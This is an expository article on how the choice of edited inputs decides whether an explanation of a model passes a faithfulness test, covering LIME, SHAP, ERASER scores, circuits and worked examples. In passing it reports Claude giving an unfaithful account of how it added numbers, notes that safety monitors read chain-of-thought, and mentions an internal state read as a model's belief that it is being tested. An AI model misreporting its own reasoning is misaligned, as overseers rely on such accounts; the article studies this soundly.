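# How the Choice of Test Edits Decides Whether a Model Explanation Passes

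## How edited inputs are used to test an explanation

An explanation of a machine-learning model's output is an account of why the model gave that output for that input. In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must state the principal reasons, and lenders now make some of these decisions with models that nobody can interpret. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses the duty to state reasons as its case study. A hospital would like to know whether a skin-cancer detector responds to the lesion or to the surgical markings beside it.

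The usual way to test whether an explanation of a model is true is to edit something and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. The evaluator might delete a word from the input, reword a question, or overwrite a number inside the model while it runs. The chosen edits, together with how often each one comes up, form the neighborhood of the test, and the same explanation can pass in one neighborhood and fail in another.

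### Four forms of explanation

For a model that labels movie reviews positive or negative, an attribution gives every word in a review an importance score, which might be 0.6 for "dull" and 0.02 for "the". A rationale selects a subset of the words as the part that mattered, without scoring them. A common way to produce a rationale is to compute an attribution and keep the few highest-scoring words.

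Language models can also explain their own answers in ordinary words, either before or after giving them. Such an account is called a self-explanation. A model's chain of thought, the step-by-step working it writes before answering, is not obviously an explanation, but people and the automated monitors that scan it for safety problems treat it as one, as Hase and Potts (2026) observe in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*.

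A circuit is a subset of a network's internal components and connections that supposedly produces some behavior, such as working out that Mary gets the apple when Mary and John go to the store and John gives an apple away. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) gives the usual condition for believing in a circuit, which is that the model should still behave as before on that task when everything outside the circuit is switched off. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 362 publications on evaluating explanations and includes representative examples and simplified stand-in models as other forms of explanation.

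### Why there is no answer key

Explanations of a neural network need testing because the network's computations are hard to interpret directly. The developer has every weight and can record every number the network computes, so in one sense has all the causes of an output. But there are a huge number of these values, and they are not organized into units like "the word 'dull'". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a study by the AI company of its own model Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports that understanding one circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, and that the tools captured only a fraction of the computation.

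Evaluators have no known correct answer to compare an explanation with. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, call evaluating explanations ill-posed for this reason, because the model's reasoning is the very thing the explanation is supposed to reveal. Human experts can't provide the correct answer either. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that a person who could tell whether the explanation was right would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

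A model's own account of how it reached an answer can also be wrong. When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude how it had worked out that 36+59 is 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. But the tracing tools showed one path estimating the sum while a parallel path computed its last digit.

Evaluators can run the model as often as they like on inputs they choose, and a useful explanation should lead to predictions about those runs. The same goes for explanations of the model's internals. When researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found a "Texas" step in its internals on the way to "Austin". On its own, this finding is a hypothesis, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The researchers who found the step then replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California,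 and the model answered "Sacramento". If the answer had stayed "Austin", that would have counted against the hypothesis.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) defines a claim in an explanation as directly verifiable when running the model on some concrete query would determine whether the claim is true. By that definition, "removing 'dull' changes the label" is directly verifiable, but "the model relied on 'dull'" is not until someone specifies what would count as relying on the word.

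### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Claude's account of its addition was plausible but, as far as the tracing tools could show, unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers cause harm when they confuse the two. They give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, it may be worse than having none.

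They also warn against taking usefulness as a sign of faithfulness. Imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the outputs with highlighted content words and doubt the others, so they would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

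Comparison with human annotations has the same problem. An annotator who marks the words that justify "negative" records a person's reasons for calling the review negative, which may differ from the model's. A strange-looking explanation is also ambiguous. If a heat map of a bird photograph highlights a patch of background, either the explanation method has failed or it has correctly shown that the model relies on the background, and Dembinsky and colleagues note that a human viewer cannot tell which. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges that a circuit, too, can look right without matching the model's computation.

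An explanation's plausibility and faithfulness may still be related. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade explanations for plausibility, and the grades correlated positively with a separate measure of faithfulness. But the sample was small, and a loose correlation is not much help in judging a single explanation, so it seems better to score the two properties separately. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) does this for explanations in which a model proposes an edit that would change its own answer. The explanation counts as faithful if the edit changes the model's prediction, and its overlap with evidence marked by humans is scored separately.

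### The four parts of a test

A test of an explanation needs a claim, a neighborhood of edited inputs, a rule for scoring each comparison, and a way of combining the scores. A description such as "We removed the important words and checked the output" leaves much of this unspecified. Shanklin and colleagues divide tests into similar parts to show how two criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

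A highlighted word has to be interpreted as a claim before it can be true or false. Highlighting "dull" might mean that the model needs "dull" to reach its answer, or that "dull" would be enough by itself. To test the first claim, an evaluator removes the word and checks whether the output changes (comprehensiveness). To test the second, the evaluator removes everything else and checks whether the output stays the same (sufficiency). Attribution scores are also ambiguous, since a score of 0.6 can be a forecast of how far the output will fall when the word is removed, or only a place in a ranking.

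Self-explanations also need interpretation, even though they are written in sentences. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that assesses two patients for heart disease. The patients differ only in age, and the model gives different answers. According to the paper, a faithful explanation should mention age. If the model's explanation lists chest pain and cholesterol but not age, the test counts the omission as a claim that age is irrelevant. This interpretation is reasonable, but the explanation doesn't state that claim.

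The neighborhood comes from an edit generator, which might be a deletion routine, a language model that writes paraphrases, or a draw from real data. Mayne and colleagues write that the validity of any evaluation of their kind "hinges" on this choice. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further and builds the choice into the definition of faithfulness, so a claim that an explanation is faithful is incomplete unless it names the edits. Under this definition, an attribution is faithful with respect to a stated set of interventions if its scores predict the effects of those interventions within a stated tolerance and the model's training covered edited states of that sort.

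For each edit, the scoring rule turns the model's response into a number. The simplest rule gives a point when the explanation implies the right label. Other rules use how much the model's confidence drops, or the squared difference between the drop an attribution implies and the actual drop.

The test then has to combine the numbers into one verdict. An average gives rare failures little weight, while using the worst case means a single odd edit can decide the result. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) raises that objection to measures of how much an explanation itself changes under small edits, where a few isolated points can set the maximum. A correlation is high when large predicted changes go with large observed ones, whether or not the sizes match.

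### A worked example

For example, a toy classifier labels a review "negative" if it contains "not good" or "dull", and "positive" otherwise. The input "The plot is not good and the acting is dull" contains both phrases, so the classifier labels it "negative".

There are three candidate explanations. Explanation A is that "dull" alone determines the label, which is "negative" when the word is present and "positive" when it isn't. The empty explanation is that the label is always "negative", which identifies no cause and implies that no edit will change the label. The correct explanation is that either phrase is enough to make the label "negative".

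The classifier outputs "negative" if the evaluator removes only "not good" or only "dull", and "positive" if the evaluator removes both. An explanation earns a point for each edit on which it implies the label the classifier outputs.

| Explanation | Remove only "not good" | Remove only "dull" | Remove both | Average over single removals | Average over all three | Paraphrases that keep both phrases |
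|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "dull" alone decides | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| Empty: always negative | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Either phrase suffices | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the same model, review and scoring rule, explanation A would get a perfect score if the evaluator only removed "not good" and a zero if the evaluator only removed "dull".

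With only the single removals, the empty explanation scores 100% and A scores 50%, even though A at least picks out a phrase that matters. Adding the double removal and giving all three edits equal weight brings these two bad explanations level at 67%. Explanation A fails only when the evaluator removes "dull" alone, and the empty explanation fails only when the evaluator removes both phrases. Let *p* be the share of edits that remove "dull" alone and *q* the share that remove both. Then A scores 1 − *p* and the empty explanation scores 1 − *q*, so A scores higher exactly when the evaluator removes both phrases more often than "dull" alone.

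The result also depends on how scores are combined. If each explanation is scored on the worst of its three removals, A and the empty explanation both get zero, and only "either phrase suffices" passes. Correlation distinguishes A from the empty explanation. Across the three removals, the label changes that A implies have a correlation of 0.5 with the actual changes, while those implied by the correct explanation have a correlation of 1. The correlation is undefined for the empty explanation because it implies no change for any removal, and a correlation requires variation. On single removals, it is undefined for all three explanations because the classifier's label never changes.

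The result also depends on what the explanation is taken to claim. Suppose explanation A were only a rationale, the highlighted word "dull". It would be true if it meant that the word is enough for the model to predict "negative", but false if it meant that the model needs the word.

This happens because the review contains two causes where one would be enough, which philosophers call overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Either rock would have broken it, so the bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown. Zhou and Shah give a textual example, a review that calls a movie "great, superb and beautiful", where deleting any one adjective doesn't change the sentiment. Reviewers often repeat themselves, so this problem is common in inputs. The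 evidence for overdetermination inside networks is less settled. Mueller reports that researchers had already found backup components in language models, which take over when the main component is disabled, but had not yet shown groups of components that are fully redundant while all of them are active.

Paraphrases that keep both phrases, such as "I found the plot not good and the acting dull", cannot separate the three explanations, because the label stays "negative", as all three imply. Such paraphrases would expose as wrong an explanation in which the label depended on the review's opening words, but they don't test what "dull" does.

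A perfect score in the table does not prove that an explanation is correct. "Any criticism suffices" is false of this classifier, yet it also scores 100% on the three removals and on the paraphrases. To expose the error, an evaluator has to both delete "not good" and change "dull" to "tedious", which switches the classifier to "positive". Šekrst and Geld see the same problem in research on natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal state into English text. In one case, the text described a state as the model's belief that it was being tested. When researchers made the prompts more realistic, the measurement moved in the expected direction, but it would also have done so if the state only tracked how artificial a prompt looked.

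### Kinds of edit

Evaluators delete, mask or replace words, or they reword the input while keeping its meaning. They also make small changes that should change the correct answer, as in contrast sets, which are groups of slightly altered test items written by experts. Some evaluators plant hints in the prompt. Hase and Potts, for example, add a line saying that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer. Others ask the model related questions and have a simulator, either a person or another model, predict its answers from the explanation. Instead of sampling inputs, some methods produce a certificate, a proof that a property holds for every input in a region. Others leave the input unchanged and replace activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted published metrics into 41 groups, 18 of which are meant to measure faithfulness directly, and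 found no universally accepted way to measure it.

### Edits that build an explanation and edits that score it

Many attribution methods also use edits to produce explanations. They repeatedly remove parts of the input, record what the model does, and summarize the results as a score for each part. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a large family of methods this way. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behavior they record, and how they summarize it. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, 2020) defines a local explanation more generally, as a simple function that approximates the model within a specified neighborhood of the input.

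A method builds an explanation using edits drawn from a fitting distribution, and an evaluator scores it using edits drawn from an evaluation distribution. The two distributions need not match, and *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves that no explanation method can be the best in every neighborhood, meaning every distribution of edits around an input.

An explanation has an advantage when it is built with the same kind of edits used to test it. Suppose someone builds an attribution for the toy classifier by removing one phrase at a time and recording whether the label changes. It never does, so both phrases get a score of zero, which is equivalent to the empty explanation. No explanation can score higher on a test that uses single removals, because these scores simply record the results of those removals. Zhou and Shah prove a general version of this. Occlusion, which scores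 each word by how much the output changes when that word alone is removed, is optimal under two published metrics that rely on single removals.

Zhou and Shah then searched directly for the ranking of words that maximizes a metric combining comprehensiveness and sufficiency. On movie-review sentences, the searched explanations scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, a popular attribution method, and 0.469 for occlusion. They found little evidence that the search had merely exploited the metric, since the searched explanations also did well on average under other metrics and were competitive in tests where the right answer was known. A high score on matched edits can therefore be informative, but other tests are needed to show that it is.

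A circuit built on one distribution of inputs can fail on another. Rai and colleagues built circuits on one version of a task and scored them on another that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. Over 136 pairs of versions, the circuits carried over in both directions in 43 cases, in only one direction in 86, and in neither in 7. In one task, the model is told which object is in each box and then asked about one of the boxes. A circuit built from prompts about the first object scored 0.93 on such prompts, where 1 matches the full model, but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Rai and colleagues take such failures as evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for different versions of a task. Whether the circuit is a faithful explanation then depends on whether it is meant to cover only prompts about the first object or prompts about any object.

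A self-explanation is text the model writes, with no fitting distribution or other specification of the inputs over which it should hold. Mayne and colleagues treat it by analogy with LIME, as an approximation that ought to predict the model's behavior on nearby inputs. LIME's procedure defines which inputs count as nearby, but for self-explanations they have to decide this themselves.

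## Explanations fitted to samples around the input

LIME runs a model on edited copies of an input and fits a simple formula to the outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier, since it needs only the model's outputs. The user defines the neighborhood by deciding how to make the copies and how much each one should count.

### How LIME works

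Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the version for text, which has four steps:

1. Make edited copies of the text, 5,000 by default. For each copy, LIME picks a number between 1 and the number of distinct words, all equally likely, and deletes that many distinct words at random, along with any repeats of them.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the probability it gives the label.
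3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−*D*²/2*ν*²), where *D* is its distance from the original and *ν* is a setting called the kernel width.
4. Fit a linear model, which starts from a constant and adds a fixed amount for each word still present. The fit makes the weighted squared error as small as possible, and the fixed amounts become the words' importance scores.

For text, the distance depends only on the share of words deleted. At the default width of 0.25, a copy with a tenth of its words deleted gets a weight of 0.98, and a copy with half of them deleted gets 0.50. At a width of 0.1, the copy with half its words deleted gets 0.014, so it barely affects the fit.

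The toy classifier from the worked example, for which either "not good" or "dull" is enough, shows how much this can matter. Treat each phrase as one feature, and give a weight of 1 to the original and to each single removal, and a weight of *w* to the copy with both phrases removed. By symmetry the two phrases get the same score *b*, so the fit chooses *b* and a constant *a* to minimize

*w*·*a*² + 2(*a* + *b* − 1)² + (*a* + 2*b* − 1)².

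The solution is *b* = 2*w*/(1 + 3*w*). If the double removal has almost no weight, both phrases score about 0, which gives the empty explanation again. If it has the same weight as the others, both score 0.5.

This happens with real models too. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the word "came" counted against the model's prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favor of it above 0.2. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width. They prove that the scores converge as the number of samples grows, but to values that still depend on the width. The number of samples their proof requires also rises steeply as the width shrinks.

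Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, found the same problem in tabular data. They trained a model on German credit records with 20 features and ran LIME at two widths, one half the other. A fifth of the scores changed sign, so the same feature counted for an applicant at one width and against them at the other. Both widths were reasonable, since the larger was the median distance between records, a common rule of thumb. The widths used in practice vary a good deal. LIME's code for tables sets the width at 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, while *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a width of 0.1 and 200 samples per explanation.

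*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) defines an explanation to include the region where it is supposed to hold. A list of highlighted words doesn't specify that region, so a reader can't tell which edits would count against the explanation.

### SHAP as a different set of weights

SHAP, the other widely used method in this family, scores features with Shapley values, which come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when that feature joins a subset of the others, averaged over all subsets. For the toy classifier, whichever phrase joins first changes the label and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5.

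KernelSHAP estimates these values with LIME's procedure and a different weighting. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats it as a special case of LIME in this sense, and notes that LIME's usual weights do not produce Shapley values. If *k* of *M* words remain, the Shapley weight is proportional to (*M* − 1)/(C(*M*, *k*)·*k*·(*M* − *k*)), where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words from *M*. With these weights, SHAP's neighborhood isn't local in the ordinary sense of staying close to the input. In a text of ten distinct words, a copy that has lost nine words counts as much as a copy that has lost one, whereas under LIME's default it counts about 41 times less.

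Amoukou and Brunel regard this as a flaw. They describe a model whose output depends on features 1 and 2 when a switch is off, and on features 3 and 4 when it is on. For an input with the switch off, changing feature 3 does not affect the output, but that feature's Shapley value is generally not zero and grows with the probability that the switch is on. LIME also gives credit to features that the model doesn't use at that input.

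Whether this is an error depends on the neighborhood. The edits behind a Shapley value include ones that flip the switch, and once the switch is on, feature 3 does matter. If the question is what the model does with the switch off, those edits don't belong in the test. (Researchers also dispute whether the values that replace removed features should depend on the features that remain.)

### Eight methods and one fitting problem

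*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight common attribution methods, LIME and KernelSHAP among them, all solve one problem. Each picks the linear model *g* that minimizes the average loss between *g* and the model *f* over edits from some neighborhood *Z* of the input *x*₀:

*g*\* = argmin over *g* in *G* of E[ℓ(*f*, *g*, *x*₀, *ξ*)], with *ξ* drawn from *Z*.

Here *G* is the class of allowed explanations, *ξ* is the edit and ℓ is the loss. The methods differ only in the neighborhood and the loss. Some match the model's output, and others match its gradient, which is how fast the output changes with each feature.

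| Method | Edits in the neighborhood | What the fit matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Set random subsets of features to zero, with more weight on small changes | Output |
| KernelSHAP | Set random subsets to zero, with Shapley weights | Output |
| Occlusion | Set one feature at a time to zero | Change in output |
| C-LIME | Add random Gaussian noise | Output |
| SmoothGrad | Add random Gaussian noise | Gradient |
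| Vanilla Gradients | Add noise that shrinks toward nothing | Gradient |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiply the whole input by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradient |
| Gradient × Input | Multiply the whole input by a number approaching 1 | Gradient |

For SmoothGrad, the derivation starts from the fact that a linear model has the same gradient everywhere, its list of weights **w**. The fit therefore minimizes the average of ‖∇*f*(*x*₀ + *ξ*) − **w**‖² over the noisy copies. The best **w** is the average of the model's gradients over those copies, which is how SmoothGrad is defined. Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and several other popular methods do not fit the scheme.

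This gives one reason why attribution methods so often disagree about the same prediction. They may each be right about different edits.

### The no free lunch theorem

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* proves the theorem behind the claim that no explanation method is best in every neighborhood. The theorem uses *d*(*f*, *G*), the smallest worst-case error that any explanation in *G* can achieve over the whole input space, or min over *g* of max over *x* of ℓ(*f*, *g*, *x*). For any explanation *g*\*, however well it fits its own neighborhood, some other neighborhood of the same input contains an edit on which *g*\* errs by at least *d*(*f*, *G*).

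For the proof, let *x*\_adv be the input on which *g*\* has its largest error, and build a new neighborhood by sampling evenly along the straight line from *x*₀ to *x*\_adv. This neighborhood includes *x*\_adv, so the largest error of *g*\* within it is also its largest error anywhere. Since *g*\* belongs to *G*, that error is at least *d*(*f*, *G*), the smallest worst-case error of any member of *G*. For text, where no straight line connects two inputs, any neighborhood that includes *x*\_adv works.

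Suppose we explain *f*(*x*) = *x*² at *x* = 0 with a straight line, on the interval from −1 to 1, using the absolute difference as the loss. The flat line *g*(*x*) = 0 is a very good explanation near the input, with an error of at most 0.01 within 0.1 of it, but the error reaches 1 at *x* = 1.

Every line has an error of at least 0.5 in size at −1, 0 or 1. To see this, let *e*(*x*) = *x*² − (*ax* + *b*) be the error of an arbitrary line. Then *e*(−1) + *e*(1) − 2*e*(0) = 2 for any *a* and *b*. If none of these three errors exceeds *m* in size, the left side is at most 4*m*, so *m* is at least 0.5. The line *g*(*x*) = 0.5 has a maximum error of exactly 0.5, so *d*(*f*, *G*) = 0.5, and the flat line's error of 1 is larger than the theorem guarantees.

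In this example, changing the neighborhood also changes which explanation has the smaller maximum error, though the theorem is about the size of errors and doesn't directly imply this. On the interval from 0 to 1, the neighborhood the proof constructs, the line *g*(*x*) = *x* − 1/8 errs by at most 0.125, and the flat line errs by up to 1. Within 0.1 of the input, the sloping line errs by up to 0.235 and the flat line by up to 0.01.

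### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is easy to overrate. Its proof allows a neighborhood of any size, so *x*\_adv might be a garbled string or an applicant aged 400. Someone who wants to know why a model rejected a particular loan application may not care that the explanation fails there. The bound also concerns only the single worst edit. The theorem would hold even if *x*\_adv came up once in a million draws from the neighborhood, and averaging over the neighborhood would then hide the error.

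The bound disappears when the model is as simple as the explanation. If *f* is a straight line, then *d*(*f*, *G*) = 0, and one explanation can be perfect in every neighborhood. So the theorem depends on what form of explanation is allowed. For the toy classifier, the best explanation made of a constant plus a score for each phrase still errs by 0.25 on some combination of phrases, while a rule such as "either phrase suffices" is correct on every combination.

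Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model might predict on other inputs, beyond what the prediction itself already reveals. They prove that a gradient, which describes how the model responds to very small edits to the input *x*₀, is uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function. For any finite sample of other inputs, one could change the function in a tiny region around *x*₀ to give it any gradient there without changing its outputs on the sample. Shapley values are also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

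Both become informative once the model's complexity is limited. For gradients, it is enough to bound the gradient and how fast it can change. For example, you can't infer anything about the squared function at *x* = 0.1 just from knowing that its slope is 0 at *x* = 0. If you also know that the slope changes by at most 2 per unit of *x*, you can work out that the output changes by at most 0.01 between those points. An explanation therefore needs some evidence of how far from the input it holds, and testing it on nearby edits is one way to get it.

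The strongest reason to take the theorem seriously in practice is an experiment with two ordinary kinds of edit that evaluators use. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* explains a neural network's predictions of national life expectancy at 100 test points, then changes the features each method ranks as least important. If the ranking is good, changing these features should barely affect the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when the test set the features to zero, while SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best when it added random noise to them. The pattern also held for home-loan data, other models, and tests that changed the most important features.

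The paper's rule for choosing among methods is that an explanation should exactly recover the model when the model is simple enough. For a linear model with continuous inputs, SmoothGrad recovers the weights, while LIME returns each weight multiplied by the feature's value. If the weight is 3 and the value is 2, SmoothGrad returns 3 and LIME returns 6. The rule favors SmoothGrad here, but 6 is the better answer for someone asking how much the prediction would fall if the feature went to zero. The rule also doesn't specify the size of the noise, and the paper tells users to pick the neighborhood that suits their context.

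### Infidelity

An evaluator could try to get around the problem by using one general formula to score every attribution. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed such a formula, which they call infidelity:

INFD(Φ, *f*, **x**) = E[(**I**·Φ − (*f*(**x**) − *f*(**x** − **I**)))²].

Here **I** is the edit, subtracted from the input **x**, and Φ is the list of importance scores. The product **I**·Φ is the drop in output that the attribution implies, and *f*(**x**) − *f*(**x** − **I**) is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two over a distribution of edits that the evaluator supplies, and lower is better. Yeh and colleagues describe this distribution only as covering "meaningful perturbations of interest". They suggest, among other options, moving the whole input to a baseline, moving subsets of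 features to it, and adding noise to the baseline.

With *f*(*x*) = *x*² again, now at *x* = 1, the attribution is a single number. Removing the feature means *I* = 1 and lowers the output by 1, so a score of 1 has infidelity 0 and a score of 2 has infidelity 1. The ranking reverses for a small edit of *I* = 0.1, which lowers the output by 0.19. The score of 2 implies a drop of 0.2 and has infidelity 0.0001, while the score of 1 implies a drop of 0.1 and has infidelity 0.0081.

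Yeh and colleagues prove that this happens generally. When edits change one feature by a vanishingly small amount, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is the gradient. When edits delete one feature at a time, the lowest-infidelity attribution multiplied by the input is occlusion, and when they delete subsets with Shapley weights, that product is the Shapley value. Infidelity is useful because it requires the evaluator to specify the distribution of edits. But it doesn't determine which distribution to use, and that choice largely decides which method wins.

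### Errors near the input and impossible samples

Even within one neighborhood, an average can be misleading about the inputs people care about most. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a small neural network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, then chose 50 points where the network gave the two groups almost equal probability. Around each point, Burger drew 3,000 Gaussian samples to fit a logistic regression as a simple surrogate for the network, and 4,500 fresh samples to test it.

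The average squared disagreement between surrogate and network was 0.0536 over the full neighborhood but 0.1094 within a distance of 0.3 of the point. Burger also reports a skill score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 if the surrogate does no better than always guessing the network's average output in that neighborhood. Skill was 0.742 overall and 0.258 close to the point. At the points themselves, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average.

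This is because only 4.3% of the samples fell within that distance, so the fit and the overall score both mostly reflect points farther out. With ten features instead of two, the same sampling rule would place only one or two samples in a billion that close. However, the experiment is a hard case because Burger chose points on the boundary between the two classes, where the network's output changes quickly, and fitted the surrogate without LIME's extra weight on nearby samples. A narrower neighborhood would probably have reduced the error near the point.

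Burger's second experiment tests whether the samples could exist. It uses five numerical features from US census records, including age, weekly hours and capital gains and losses. Adding independent Gaussian noise produced physically impossible records 72.9% of the time, compared with 73.2% for noise that preserved the correlations between features. Resampling from the 150 most similar real people produced none. Nearly all the impossible records resulted from negative capital gains or losses, which the census records as non-negative amounts. For someone with zero of each, random noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three-quarters of samples.

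With a different set of features that left out capital gains and losses, LIME's own sampler broke the physical constraints in only 0.2% of samples, so the 73% figure shouldn't be taken as a failure rate for LIME. As Burger acknowledges, an impossible sample also doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong. It does mean that the surrogate was partly fitted to the model's outputs for people who can't exist, and the model's training may not have made those outputs sensible. A developer can also deliberately build a model that behaves differently on sampled edits than on real inputs.

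The third experiment casts the most doubt on using a test of fit to pick out the right explanation. Burger explained 250 census predictions using samples from similar real people, then shuffled the values within each feature to break the links between features. The shuffling changed which feature ranked first in 20.4% of cases. Yet the surrogates fitted the model about equally well on the 50 nearest real people held out for testing, with a squared disagreement of 0.00642 before shuffling and 0.00656 after. Some of the change in ranking is due to chance, since drawing a second sample in the original way changed the top feature in 8.0% of cases. That still leaves many cases in which two explanations rank different features first and the test can't distinguish between them.

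LIME's own sampler changed the results much more. In 90% of cases, the top feature differed from the one found with real people, and the disagreement rose to 0.01718. Burger cautions that this sampler differs in several ways, including how widely it spreads its samples, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause. The test also favors samples of real people, because it scores every surrogate on real people.

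### Fluent edits in place of deleted words

A sentence with random words missing is the text equivalent of an impossible census record. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, argue that a classifier's output on "movie bad" is unreliable because its training text was fluent. Their method still picks which words to keep and which to change, but a language model fills the gaps, leaving the kept words exactly as they were. The language model is instructed to preserve the predicted label in half of the 20 samples and to push the text toward a different label in the other half. LIME-LLM then fits a linear model as usual.

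The authors tested it on 150 sentences that classifiers had labeled correctly and compared the word scores with the words human annotators had marked as important. Their main measure is the chance that a marked word outranks an unmarked one, so random word scores would give 0.5.

| Method | Movie sentiment | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
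| Free paraphrasing (LLiMe) | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues measured agreement with people, although they describe these results as gains in fidelity. They say in their limitations section that their main aim was alignment with human rationales, in contrast to work that tests faithfulness by editing inputs. Restricting the test to correct predictions makes it more likely that the model and the annotators relied on the same words, but doesn't guarantee it.

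Human judgment can also enter the explanation through the edit generator. The method tends to mask words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, and a language model asked to flip a label will tend to change the words a person would change. The prompts were also refined using words marked as important in training examples. Some of the agreement with annotators may therefore come from the edits rather than the classifier.

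LIME's low scores also need explaining. Mihaila and colleagues say that broken sentences carry no signal about grammar, but a lack of signal would give a score near 0.5, not 0.255. LIME tended to rank the marked words below the others, and reversing its ranking would raise the score to 0.745, above LIME-LLM's 0.598. The size of the improvement over LIME is hard to interpret until we know why LIME ranked the words this way.

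Fluency alone doesn't account for the gains. Free paraphrasing also produces fluent text, but it scored below LIME on movie sentiment, perhaps because it changes many words at once and the linear fit can't separate their effects. The results also depend on which language model writes the edits. On sentiment, LIME-LLM scored 0.681 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, slightly above Integrated Gradients, and 0.578 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, below it. A direct test of faithfulness would check whether LIME-LLM's linear model predicts the classifier's outputs better than LIME's does on new fluent edits from a different generator.

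## Deleting, masking and replacing words

Most tests of rationales and attributions use cruder edits than a language model's rewrites. Many just delete words, as ERASER does. This 2020 benchmark for explanations of text classifiers made sufficiency and comprehensiveness standard scores.

### Two scores from the ERASER benchmark

Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the model assigns to its predicted label for a text *x*, and let *r* be the rationale. In the form that Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give them, the scores are:

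sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r* alone)

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *r*).

Each score is a drop in confidence, so a good rationale has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) uses the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as an example. The model gives it a 0.78 probability of being positive, and 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, so the sufficiency of those two words is 0.06. Suppose that deleting them instead, which leaves "a witty movie", lowered the probability to 0.60. Their comprehensiveness would then be 0.18.

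To measure an attribution's sufficiency or comprehensiveness, researchers must first turn it into a rationale by choosing how many of the top-ranked words to include. Hase and colleagues average each score over four sizes, keeping the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words for sufficiency and removing the same shares for comprehensiveness.

The evaluator must also decide what, if anything, to put in place of the missing words. They can close the gap, insert a special mask token, set the word's internal representation to zero, or substitute other words. (Researchers who switch off activations inside a model face a similar choice between zeros and averages.) *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that results depend on this choice and recommends comparing methods only under identical edits. This makes the comparison fair but leaves open which edit to use.

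### Lost information or a strange input

Deleting words from a movie review can leave text that nobody would write, such as "gorgeous seductive". If the model's confidence falls on that text, the deleted words may have carried information, or the model may handle such text badly. Hooker and colleagues raised this out-of-distribution problem in 2019 as a reason to distrust deletion tests.

Hase and colleagues agree that there is a problem but think this account of it is incomplete. They argue that the cause is unambiguous for a single trained model, because replacing the words changed the prediction. The question of what the model would have predicted if such inputs had been familiar is about a different model, trained on different data.

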